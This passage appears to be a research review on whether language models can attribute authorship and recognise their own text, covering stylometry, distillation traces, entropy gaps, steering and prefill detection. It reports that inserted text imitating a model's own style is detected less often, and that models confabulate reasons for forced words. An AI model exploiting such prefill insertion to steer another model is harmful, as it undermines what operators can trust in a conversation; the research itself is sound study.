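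Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed about 90% of the texts by an older model, Kimi K2, to Claude, but their explanations cited few of Claude's distinctive traits. They seem to have defaulted to a familiar name. A real resemblance to Claude better explains the same error on texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three strong detectors noted Claude's dry wit in those texts. Opus 5.5 also noted endings that return to the opening, and Argon noted spaced dashes and asides in parentheses.

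The researchers then measured style without using a language model as the judge. They counted 166 features in each text: the 150 most common words, plus 16 features of punctuation, sentences and formatting. They converted each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that genre, and averaged the z-scores over each author's texts. The distance between authors A and B, a measure called Burrows' Delta, is the average gap between their scores:

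Δ(A, B) = (1/166) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

If one author uses "but" half a standard deviation more than average and another uses it half a standard deviation less, that word contributes a gap of 1. Two identical styles would have a distance of 0, but two random halves of one author's texts are about 0.2 apart. Except for Qwen3.8 27B, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were 0.21 to 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model, almost as close as two halves of one author's texts are to each other. Those companies' earlier models were at least 0.27 away.

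The closer an author was to Claude relative to GPT by these distances, the more of its texts the detectors attributed to Claude, with a rank correlation of 0.85. So most of the wrong answers reflect how the texts read.

All recent models might be growing more alike, which could be the only reason Kimi K3 resembles Claude. Clark and colleagues had found that new models from several companies share a dense style that packs more information into fewer words. To control for this, Desai and colleagues used six measures of density to predict each stylistic feature, subtracted the predictions, and recalculated the distances. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still nearest to a Claude model in all three genres, and the newest Qwen and MiniMax models were still nearest to a GPT model. But Kimi K3's move toward Claude shrank to 48% of its original size, so a general trend may account for about half of it. The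 moves toward GPT did not shrink.

This is good evidence that Kimi K3 writes like Claude, but weaker evidence that distillation is the reason. The distances also can't identify a particular teacher. MiniMax M2.5 was nearest to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and M3 was nearest to GPT-5.6 Sol on news and opinion pieces, but each MiniMax model came out before the model it resembled. A model could also pick up some of Claude's style from the web, where by one estimate 31% of good-quality text in August 2026 was AI-generated.

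Distillation doesn't always leave such marks, either. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had collected more of Claude's outputs than any other company and had used them for Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7. Yet Fable 5.2 named Alibaba for 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B. Perhaps the collected outputs contained little ordinary prose, or Alibaba removed the traces. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a trace that would be easy to spot. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the responses the researchers checked. But a customized prompt template can suppress such habits during distillation, according to the paper.

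A model can also pick up another model's style from a conversation, without any training. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), researchers had one model take over a conversation that another had begun, and the second model's next reply shifted toward the first model's style. The shift was smaller when they rewrote the earlier replies in the second model's own style. This can't explain Kimi K3's style, since it wrote from fresh prompts, but it makes attribution less reliable for text from long or shared conversations.

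### Does naming the author amount to recognizing one's own text?

Desai and colleagues did not ask any detector whether it had written a text. But four of the five detectors were also among the 34 models that wrote the texts, so their results on their own texts offer a clue about whether they can recognize their own writing. The fifth, Fable 5.2, was the best detector but wrote none of the texts. The table shows how often each of the four named the right company for its own texts, alongside the three strong detectors' results on the same texts.

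| Author | The author itself | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.8% | 97.3% | (author) | 95.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 86.7% | 100% | 98.7% | (author) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 0% |

No model did better on its own texts than the other strong detectors did. For example, Google's Argon identified Opus 5.5's texts as Anthropic's more often than Opus 5.5 did. The strong detectors also had no general advantage on their own company's texts. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.3% of Claude texts and for every text from OpenAI and Google. Sol scored highest on OpenAI's texts, but it usually answered "OpenAI" regardless of the text's source.

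Opus 5.5 failed to name Anthropic for 12 of its own 74 texts, but for only one of the 225 texts by the three older Claude models. If it had some private sense of its own writing and used it here, its own texts should have been the easiest to identify. The results look more like those of an outside expert who knows the older Claude models well and has read little by the newest one.

A model could still use attribution as a step toward recognition, by reasoning that a text sounds like Claude and that it is Claude itself. How well this worked would depend on which other authors were in the test. If Opus 5.5 had claimed every text it attributed to Anthropic, it would have claimed 84% of its own texts and 25% of everyone else's. Its accuracy would have been 79% with the two groups weighted equally, which most researchers would call clear recognition. But it would also have claimed 224 of the 225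 texts by other Claude models. In a test with only Claude authors, the same rule would score 42%, which is worse than guessing.

A model can also recognize a text as its own without being able to name the author. It might do so because every word is the one it would have chosen, without knowing what "Claude" or "DeepSeek" writing is like. Some models also misstate their own name, so a model could recognize its own text and still name the wrong company. DeepSeek's score of zero on its own texts therefore doesn't prove that it can't recognize them.

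A better test would ask the same model, for each text, which model wrote it and whether the text is its own. The other texts should come from the models most closely related to it. If Opus 5.5 labeled all the texts "Claude" but claimed its own more often than those by Opus 5, it would have to be using something more specific than a style shared by the company's models.

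## What changes inside a model when it reads its own text?

A large chat model is more certain about what comes next when it reads its own text. G. and Lindsey measured this in models from five developers in May 2026, without asking the models anything about authorship. Every model was more certain while reading its own answers than while reading the other models' answers to the same questions. This is recognition only in the sense that the model's predictions depend on who wrote the text. Much of the effect could come from familiarity, since text that follows a model's own habits is easy for it to predict.

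### Measuring certainty instead of asking

A base model learns by predicting text that already exists, so its predictions never change what it reads next. When a chat model writes a reply, however, every token it generates becomes part of its context. G. and Lindsey suspected that post-training might therefore lead models to process their own output differently from other text. If so, the difference should show in their predictions even when nobody mentions authorship.

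They measure the model's certainty by feeding it a finished text, recording the entropy of its prediction at each position and averaging the results. The model generates nothing during the measurement, so it can read another model's answer in exactly the same way as its own.

The first comparison used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Its median entropy on its own chat replies was 0.02 nats, equivalent to choosing between two tokens when one has a probability of 99.7%. On ordinary web pages, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to choosing among nearly six equally likely tokens. But web pages and chat replies differ in subject, style, formatting and author, so this comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

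### Five models read one another's answers

For a fairer test, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" The models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.)

Llama then read all the answers in three formats: in the Assistant's turn of a chat, in the user's turn, and as text without chat formatting. In all three, its entropy was lowest on its own answers. Placing the answers in the Assistant's turn lowered its entropy further and widened the gap between its own answers and the others. Authorship and formatting have separate effects, so an experiment that changes both at once will confound their effects.

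The researchers had each of the five models read all five models' answers in the Assistant's turn, and each had its lowest entropy on its own. If each model's lowest score were equally likely to fall on any of the five sets, this would happen by chance about once in 3,000 tries. If Llama's answers were just easier to predict than the others', all five models should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers. The pattern also held when the researchers told all five models to write as a pirate, or as a scientist.

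The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on these texts regardless of who wrote them. This confirms that Llama's answers aren't unusually easy for models in general to predict. It is weaker evidence about whether base models recognize their own text, because the chat version wrote the answers counted as Llama's own.

Two studies on training models to reason found a similar gap, although neither was about recognition. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had higher entropy when it continued a solution started by the much smaller Gemma-2-2B than when it continued its own. The difference faded after several steps of reasoning. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that a model's entropy is higher along a teacher model's solution than along its own.

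### Larger models and later stages of training

G. and Lindsey repeated the measurement with eleven chat models in four size classes and found that the gap widened with each class. They compared each model's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on the answers from the five-model test. Models with about 2 billion weights showed no gap and sometimes had slightly higher entropy on their own answers. At about 70 billion weights, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

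Some of this trend may come from the texts being compared. All five comparison models had at least 27 billion weights, so a small model was comparing its own answers with those of much stronger writers. If strong models write more orderly text, which is easier for any reader to predict, the small models' own answers would be at a disadvantage. Comparing small models with one another would show whether this happens.

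To find out when the effect appears during training, the researchers used OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developer, Ai2, published a copy after each stage. After pre-training come three stages:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example dialogues.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor the better of two candidate answers.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt problems and rewards answers that a program can confirm are correct.

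Each copy read its own answers and those from the five-model test.

| Latest stage | In the Assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | almost no gap | almost no gap |
| SFT | lower entropy on its own text | higher entropy on its own text |
| DPO | lower on its own text | lower on its own text |
| RLVR | gap somewhat wider | gap wider still |

The effect depended on the label that marks a turn as the Assistant's after SFT, but no longer did after DPO. The results at these two stages are surprising because in both, the model learns from a fixed set of examples instead of from text it generates as it trains. Ackerman and Panickssery had suggested that a chat model learns what its own writing is like by seeing its outputs during post-training. The OLMo-3 results show that at least this implicit effect can arise without that exposure.

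G. and Lindsey propose that a cascade could be responsible. Training on the Assistant's replies makes the model more confident during the Assistant's turn. Its replies then contain fewer surprising tokens, and if reading fewer surprising tokens itself lowers the entropy of its predictions, the model becomes more confident still.

This evidence comes from only one model's training, and the result for the base model is hard to interpret. The researchers compared the base model's answers with polished answers by chat models. The base model's answers probably ramble more, which would raise its entropy on its own text and could hide a small gap.

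### How one token changes the next prediction

The cascade depends on a link between the surprise of the tokens a model reads and its certainty about later ones. G. and Lindsey measured the link one token at a time. They gave the model a fixed context and recorded the entropy of its prediction. Then they added a single token and recorded the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this with twenty different tokens, from the model's first choice to much less likely ones, so only the added token could account for the differences. The results roughly followed a straight line:

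ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β

- H is the entropy of the prediction before the researchers add the token.
- ΔH is the change in entropy, H′ − H, where H′ is the entropy of the next prediction.
- S is the surprise of the added token.
- (S − H)/H is the relative excess surprise, which measures how much more surprising the token was than the model expected, as a fraction of H.
- a is the sensitivity of entropy to that excess.
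- β is the relative change in entropy after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

They fitted the line in three conditions: the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B about to begin a reply to one of the 20 questions, the same model reading web text, and the base version reading web text. The sensitivity a was similar in all three. The intercept β was close to zero for both models on web text but strongly negative when the chat model was about to reply.

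For example, if a model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, H is 0.325 nats. Suppose that a = 0.1 and β = −0.1, values chosen only for easy arithmetic. If the likely token comes next, S is 0.105 and the relative excess surprise is (0.105 − 0.325)/0.325, or about −0.68. The relative change in entropy is 0.1 × (−0.68) − 0.1, or about −0.17, so entropy falls by 17% to 0.27 nats. If the unlikely token comes next, S is 2.303 and the relative excess surprise is about 6.08. The relative change in entropy is about 0.61 − 0.1 = 0.51, so entropy rises by 51% to 0.49 nats.

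The table adds the case where β is zero and the averages for two authors. One is the model itself, which uses the tokens 90% and 10% of the time, and the other is a writer who uses them equally often.

| Next token | Entropy afterwards if β = 0 | Entropy afterwards if β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The likely one | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| The unlikely one | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Average, model's own text | 0.33 | 0.29 |
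| Average, other writer's text | 0.41 | 0.38 |

On the model's own text, surprise equals entropy on average, so the excess averages zero and the average relative change is β. On the other writer's text, the excess is positive on average, and entropy ends up higher. In this example, the gap between the two authors is the same size whether β is zero or negative.

A negative β means that the model's entropy falls (it becomes more certain) even when tokens are no less surprising than expected. This happens under chat formatting. On web text, β is near zero, so entropy stays level unless tokens are more or less surprising than expected.

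The negative β may come from the position and kind of text measured, which would be a simpler explanation than the model knowing that it is writing. The researchers took the chat measurements at the very start of a reply, where the first word often settles much of what follows. They took the others in the middle of web pages, so position and kind of text changed along with the formatting. The value also can't hold throughout a reply, because a 10% drop at every token would leave about a third of the entropy after ten tokens and almost none after fifty.

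A separate experiment supports the part of the equation that involves surprise. The researchers let the base version of Llama write freely at different temperatures, a setting that controls how strongly the software favors likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, where the software follows the model's probabilities exactly, entropy stayed roughly level. At lower temperatures, the text contained fewer surprises than the model's probabilities implied, and entropy fell as the text went on. At a high temperature, entropy rose. The equation predicts this pattern when β is near zero.

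### Changing surprise from the inside

So far the link is only a correlation, because unlikely tokens differ from likely ones in meaning as well as in how surprising they are. To test for a causal role, G. and Lindsey changed Llama's internal activity directly without changing the text.

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, 80 in this case, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The researchers grouped recorded activity by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high surprise, which means the activity encodes surprise. They then had the model read new contexts and shifted the activity in the first half of its layers toward the average for a chosen level of surprise, a method called steering.

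Steering toward high surprise raised the entropy of the model's next prediction, and steering toward low surprise lowered it. Llama's activity also encodes the entropy of its own prediction along a curve, but steering along that curve across a range of 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. It is therefore unlikely that just any disturbance of the activity would have had the same effect as steering surprise, although the researchers used different layers and strengths in the two tests.

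The experiment shows that the internal representation of surprise can change a model's certainty. G. and Lindsey say this effect explains part of the gap between a model's own text and other text, but the experiment doesn't show how much. They also don't know how surprise affects entropy. One component could be the "entropy neurons" described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), individual units that affect the entropy of a model's predictions far more than other units do, though nobody has connected them to the steering result.

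Another finding suggests that a model's own text changes more than its certainty. The researchers recorded Llama's activity in the same kind of chat, once with its own replies and once with replies by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The activity encoded surprise and entropy in both cases, but in almost completely different directions. The model and the formatting were the same, so the replies must have made the difference. However, Qwen is a much smaller model, so the change could reflect weaker writing. Repeating the test with replies from an equally strong model would show whether it does.

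### Familiar text or a sense of self?

All of this could happen in a model with no notion of itself. *Learning from Mistakes* says its entropy gap arises because another model's text puts the reading model in contexts it would rarely have produced itself. A model can be more confident in familiar contexts without recognizing the text as its own. The equation also fits this explanation because it has no term for authorship, and base models are about as sensitive to surprise as chat models.

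Experiments with different personas also fit this explanation. G. and Lindsey had Llama write text under one of eight personas, then read it under the same persona or a different one. Llama's entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. The same weights had written every text, so the model's certainty depended on the persona as well as the weights. The researchers conclude that entropy is lower when the text is more likely under the current persona and when the model has had more training in that kind of context.

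However, low entropy alone does not make a model label a text as its own. G. found that Llama labels memorized passages as not its own, even though its entropy is very low when it reads them. When G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama could report a prefill, its reports relied on a different mechanism from the one described here. The entropy gap therefore supports the claim that a model processes its own text differently more strongly than the claim that it can recognize the text as its own.

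The label on a text can also matter when authorship stays the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical short descriptions in an Assistant, user or system message (the last usually holds a developer's instructions). The researchers had prepared all the texts, so none was the model's own. In 13 of 25 models with downloadable weights, internal activity distinguished the Assistant version from the other two. In these 13 models, switching to or from the Assistant label also generally changed next-token predictions more than switching between user and system did.

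Formatting accounts for part of this. Qwen3.8-27B's standard chat format adds an empty reasoning block to the Assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues removed the block and tested the model without reasoning, the number of layers that distinguished the Assistant version fell from all 64 to 9. Without the five-model test, in which every answer had the same label, researchers could easily mistake these formatting effects for recognition of an author.

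Li and colleagues' study includes models released in 2026, whereas the five in G. and Lindsey's main test date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may behave differently even with the same design. For example, Qwen3.8-27B set the Assistant's messages apart, but Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B did not. G. and Lindsey's questions were also short and simple. Models now often work as agents, with contexts that mix their own text with files, web pages and the output of other programs. The researchers don't know whether the entropy effect persists when the author changes every few lines.

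### Reading authorship from a model's activity

A model's internal activity may contain enough information for someone else to identify a text's author, even if the model itself makes little use of the difference between its own text and other text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, ICML 2026) tested this with four small open models, three from the Llama family and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. The paper covers two signals, one already present in ordinary text and one that the researchers add.

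To look for the natural signal, the researchers had each model write a one- or two-sentence summary of each of 8,192 BBC articles. They fed these and the BBC's own summaries back to the model, averaged its activity at one layer over each summary, and trained a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's score is how often it ranks a random summary by the model above a random one by a person, and guessing would score 50%. When the input contained only the summary, the scores ranged from 98.6% to 99.99%.

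Perplexity worked almost as well when the article came before the summary, scoring 97% to 99.7%. It failed without the article, scoring 47% to 52% for the three Llama models and 32% for Ministral. Ministral's score means that the BBC's summaries were usually more predictable to it than its own. The researchers suspect that some of the BBC's summaries were in its training data. A model's own text is therefore not always the most predictable to it, especially without the original prompt.

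The second signal is a kind of watermark. While a model writes, the researchers add a fixed random pattern to its activity at a middle layer. The pattern changes only 0.3% of the values there, and the text reads normally. An unaltered copy of the model then reads the text, and a small neural network uses that copy's activity to identify which of two patterns was added during writing. On whole texts, it scored at least 99% for the two models with 8 billion weights and between 84% and 96% for the smaller ones.

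The main result in the abstract of *LLM Self-Recognition*, an accuracy of over 98%, is for this watermark. It measures how well researchers can recover a mark they put there, so it isn't evidence that models recognize ordinary text. The result still shows that traces of a model's internal state survive in its words and reappear when the same model reads them. The traces were lost when a model with a different design had written the text.

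The natural signal also has a problem, because the comparison texts were all written by people. Ardoin and colleagues tested each classifier on summaries by the other models too. The one trained on Llama-3.1-8B was 98.0% accurate when the machine-written summaries were Llama's and 98.7% accurate when they were Ministral's, so it had evidently learned to tell machine writing from human writing. Ministral's classifier was more selective. Its accuracy fell from 99.9% on Ministral's summaries to between 77% and 81% on those by the Llama models.

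Separating a model's text from another model's is harder. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recorded Qwen3-8B's final-layer activity and found the main directions in which it varied for each author's texts. They assigned each new text to the author whose directions fit it better, then pushed the model's answer to match. With this method, Qwen3-8B distinguished its own text from human text 99.5% of the time, from ChatGPT's 94%, from that of a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B 73.5%, and from Llama-3.1-8B's 66%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in recognizing its own text was between 60% and 76%, depending on the other author.

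A readable signal also doesn't mean that the model has knowledge of itself. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained classifiers to separate human from AI-written German texts using the internal activity of six base models and their chat versions. These classifiers worked well, but so did others that used no model activity and only counted words and short phrases. The models had the information because it was in the text. When Laubrock asked the models directly whether a person or an AI had written each text, their answers failed to separate the two kinds of text and often rated the human texts as more likely to be AI-written.

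## How does a model decide whether to say that it wrote a text?

A model's answer to "Did you write this?" depends partly on how much the text sounds like the Assistant, whether it fits what the model was about to write, and how the conversation labels it. When researchers altered the internal activity connected with each of these factors, the answers changed. No single mechanism explains all the results, and most of the detailed evidence comes from a few open models and several versions of Claude.

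### A direction that controls the claim

The first evidence came from the chat version of Llama 3 8B, in which Ackerman and Panickssery looked for a direction that separates "I wrote this" from "someone else did". A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to a model's activity, which researchers can add or remove while the model runs.

The researchers started with 734 pairs of texts, each with one text by the model and one by a person. The model had judged both texts in each pair confidently and correctly when shown them one at a time. The researchers asked about each text again as a multiple-choice question, in which "me" was sometimes answer A and sometimes answer B. The model answered correctly about 68% of the time, and in 290 pairs it was right about both texts. For those pairs, the researchers subtracted the model's average activity on the human texts from its average activity on its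 own texts. They then removed any part of the difference that came from merely choosing an answer such as "A", "Yes" or "I".

The most effective direction came from layer 16, halfway through the model, at the last token before the answer. When the researchers added enough of it, the model claimed to have written every text, and when they subtracted it, the model denied writing any of them. Adding it had no effect on an unrelated yes-or-no task about people's names, so it does not simply make the model agree. The direction also changed answers to open questions. When asked who wrote a news report about election lawsuits, the model normally guessed a journalist, but with the direction added it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

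Forcing an answer this way does not prove that the model ordinarily uses the direction, so the researchers also removed the direction from the model's activity. The chat model then claimed authorship of under 30% of texts, down from about 50%, while the base version's answers did not change. The chat model therefore relies on the direction for many of its claims, but something else must support the rest.

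The direction also affects how the model treats a text as it reads. The researchers added the direction to every token of a text but not to the answer token, a method they call coloring. The model became more likely to claim that it wrote the colored text. Coloring also worked in paired tests, where the model answers only "1" or "2", so the direction must do more than push the model toward the word "me".

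The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, while those that activated it in reverse were unpleasant or technical. Ackerman and Panickssery think the early layers register this style and the middle layers turn it into a decision. In both versions of Llama, the model's own texts activated the direction more than human texts did, but the activation predicted the model's answer only in the chat version, and only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.1.

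The researchers built the direction by contrasting the model's texts with human ones, so it may represent "a chat assistant wrote this" more than "I wrote this". Zhou and colleagues also point out that adding the direction makes the model claim to have written more texts without making it more accurate.

Llama 3 8B could have scored nearly perfectly by choosing the more predictable text in each pair, because its own continuations had lower perplexity than the human ones in 99% of pairs. But it did not appear to use this information. The correlation between perplexity and the model's answers did not exceed 0.16 in any comparison.

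### Which persona claims whose text

G. studied the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and found that its claims of authorship depend heavily on which character it is playing. In its default Assistant persona, it gave an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 to having written its own one-sentence news summaries. The probability was about as high for summaries by its base version, even though the Assistant had not written them, and near zero for human-written text and memorized passages.

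Memorized passages have very low entropy, so this result rules out the simplest theory, that a model claims to have written any text it can easily predict. Perhaps the model can tell who wrote them. G. reports that this model can identify famous writers from a few snippets, and that this ability seems to share some internal features with its judgments about its own text.

In the main experiment, G. had the model summarize 30 news articles under each of 22 personas. The model then judged every set of summaries under each of the same personas and as the default Assistant. This gives a matrix of 23 readers by 22 writers, where each entry is the average probability that the reader claims to have written the writer's text. The table shows six entries.

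| Persona reading | Persona that wrote the text | Probability of claiming it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Librarian | 0.89 |
| Assistant | Pirate | 0.05 |
| Pirate | Dragon | 0.97 |
| Dragon | Pirate | 0.30 |
| Dragon | Poet | 0.96 |
| Poet | Dragon | 0.18 |

Personas claimed their own summaries with an average probability of 0.78. They also tended to claim summaries by similar personas, which fell into two groups: plain-spoken characters such as the Assistant, the librarian and the professor, and colorful ones such as the pirate, the dragon and the wizard. Personas rarely claimed text from the other group. Within the colorful group, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries far more often than the dragon claimed the pirate's.

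When the Assistant reads a text, a difference in entropy predicts well how likely it is to claim that it wrote the text. G. took the model's average entropy when it read a text as the Assistant and subtracted its average entropy when it read the same text as the persona that wrote it. The larger this difference, the less likely the Assistant was to claim the text, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 personas. The distance between the two personas' internal activity predicted the claims slightly better, with a correlation of −0.88.

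For the colorful readers, this comparison between reader and writer doesn't work, but comparing the reader with the Assistant works better. When the model plays a pirate, it tends to say it wrote a text if it finds the text easier to predict as the pirate than as the Assistant, even if it would find the text easier still to predict as a dragon. G. tried 23 personas as the point of comparison, and the Assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive readers.

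### A test against the Assistant

G. suggests that the model carries out something like a likelihood-ratio test, a standard way to weigh two explanations of the same evidence. One explanation is that the current persona, e, wrote the text x. The other is that the Assistant wrote it. The test compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text under each:

log ratio = log q_e(x) − log q_Assistant(x)

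This equals the text's total surprise to the model as the Assistant minus its total surprise as persona e. A positive result favors "I wrote it".

Suppose a model playing a pirate reads ten tokens written in the persona of a dragon. In this invented example, the model's average surprise per token is 1.4 nats as the pirate, 1.7 as the Assistant and 1.1 as the dragon.

| Alternative author | Log ratio | Ratio | Probability that the pirate wrote it |
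|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10 × (1.7 − 1.4) = 3 | about 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Dragon | 10 × (1.1 − 1.4) = −3 | about 1 to 20 | 5% |

The last column assumes that the two authors were equally likely before the pirate read anything. The pirate would reject the text if it compared itself with the right alternative, but would claim it if it compared itself with the Assistant. The real model claims the text with a probability of 0.97.

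An instruction such as "You are a pirate" shifts the model's activity away from the Assistant's. G. proposes that the model can in effect undo that shift, which might be why it uses the Assistant for comparison. It has no instruction describing the dragon, so it cannot make the same comparison with the dragon.

The evidence for this test is correlational. G. found no part of the network that computes the ratio, and measured average entropy, which is related to the ratio but not the same. When G. used the pattern to predict the claims of a persona left out of the analysis, the correlation with its actual claims was 0.47. The theory also doesn't cover the Assistant, the default character that most people talk to. When the Assistant is the reader, the two explanations are identical, so the log ratio is always zero. G. tried the base model as the alternative in that case, and it did no better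 than many personas.

G. also altered the model's activity along a direction related to entropy while the model judged whether it had written each of 40 summaries, 20 of its own and 20 by people. Before any change, the model gave a probability of 0.85 that it had written its own summaries and 0.16 that it had written the human ones. Pushing all the activity toward low entropy raised both probabilities to about 0.99, and pushing it toward high entropy lowered both to about 0.05. Signals related to entropy can therefore cause a claim of authorship, at least in this model.

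They do not seem to work by making the text itself look familiar. When G. pushed only the activity on the instructions before the summary toward low entropy, the probability that the model claimed human summaries as its own rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Pushing only the activity on the summary, toward low or high entropy, made the model stop claiming its own text and never made it claim human text. The direction mostly tracks average entropy over the preceding context, which may be why changing it on the instructions has more effect. G. concludes that several overlapping signals probably contribute to the judgment.

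### Words the model did not choose

During a conversation, a model's internal activity from before a reply is still available to it, so it could check whether the reply matches what it was about to write. It lacks this evidence for a text from elsewhere. Researchers can use prefills to test whether the model makes this check.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to read a sentence and give the first word that came to mind. He then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 usually answered that the word was an accident.

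Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern that represents "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the forced answer. He had obtained this pattern by comparing the model's activity when someone asks about bread with its average activity for 100 other words. This time, the model often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

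He tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. As a control, he added the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect came from the matching pattern and not just from disturbing the model's activity. Adding the right pattern did not have the same effect when he did it after the forced answer, while the model read the question about that answer. The model therefore seems to use its earlier activity to decide whether a word was its own. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in most of the other Claude models.

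It is less clear whether that earlier activity amounts to an intention. The model might look up a word it had already prepared, or it might go back to the sentence, now influenced by the idea of bread, and work out from scratch what it would have answered. Lindsey treats these as two ends of a spectrum. He also thinks the mechanism could be narrow and only check whether an output is likely given the earlier activity.

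G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of prompts, one open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and one specific ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). When given the open prompt 50 times, the chat model chose the same topic much more consistently than the base model did, which suggests that it largely settles on a topic before it starts writing. The researchers told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its answer, and asked it to answer the question, examine its answer and judge whether this had happened.

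The researchers then replaced the keys and values the model had stored for one prompt with those for the other, without changing the visible text. Keys and values are two lists of numbers that a model saves for each token and uses when it processes later tokens.

| What the model had done | Stored prompt swapped in | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the open prompt freely | Specific prompt on another topic | False report of a prefill, in all eight topics |
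| Answered the open prompt after a prefill such as "Haggis is" | Specific prompt on the prefilled topic | Probability of reporting the prefill fell sharply in all five topics tested |

Before the second kind of swap, the model gave a prefill a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

The swap flipped the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to examine it. By then the model had read the whole answer, so any effect of familiar or unfamiliar words on its entropy had already happened. The model must therefore make the comparison when it has to give a verdict, whereas the drop in entropy on its own text builds up as it reads.

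A second test supports the same conclusion. The researchers split the effect of the swap into the part that lay along the model's internal representations of entropy and surprise and the part that did not. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the second alone reproduced the whole effect. So for this task, the explicit report and the entropy effect rely on different mechanisms. This may not apply to every question about authorship, since a direction related to entropy could change the answer in G.'s experiment on news summaries.

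The swap result also has a simpler explanation than a stored intention. A model whose saved numbers come from "Describe haggis" has in effect been given a different question, and it could report a prefill because an answer about pizza doesn't fit that question. Poor fit doesn't fully explain why the model detected the original haggis prefill, since haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food". But the model could have detected that prefill from its wording. The prefills came from answers to the specific prompts, while an answer to an open prompt more naturally begins by announcing a choice.

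### Style and misleading clues

More recent models can also detect prefills, though not reliably. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used questions with two harmless options, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favoring the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

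Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on whether they were in its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. It never raised a false alarm on an untouched conversation. Detection depended strongly on how the question was worded, and with the most helpful prompting the model detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Warning models about prefills in advance also made them raise more false alarms. St. Amand and colleagues had found that twelve earlier models performed close to chance when asked about a single text in their own turn. Newer models may be better at this, or text that contradicts a model's preferences may be easier to spot.

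Style was an important clue. The Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often when a different model had rephrased it, and less often when it imitated the tested model's own answers. Checking the text against an earlier plan would not explain this, because the inserted text argued for the same option in either style.

Other clues had little to do with authorship. In records of coding tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. In another case, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for its answer, and removing them changed the results substantially, so a model could answer correctly by noticing a quirk of the test rather than by recognizing the writing.

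Models also rarely bring up whether they wrote a text unless asked. When Wang and colleagues replaced one of the assistant's turns and asked the model to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the change.

### What the conversation's labels say

A model could also answer a question about authorship just by reading the label on a message. Li and colleagues showed the 25 open models identical texts under different labels and asked whether "you", "the user" or "the system" had written each message.

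Only seven models chose "you" clearly more often for messages labeled as the Assistant's. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for those messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven is surprisingly few, given that the answer was written in the context. The labeled message opened the conversation, which is a little unnatural, but only five of 17 models succeeded when the order was more normal.

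All seven were among the 13 models with what the researchers call a self-index, meaning internal activity that set the Assistant's messages apart. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 0.4% (1,716 in 480,700). The other six models with a self-index didn't use it to answer the question.

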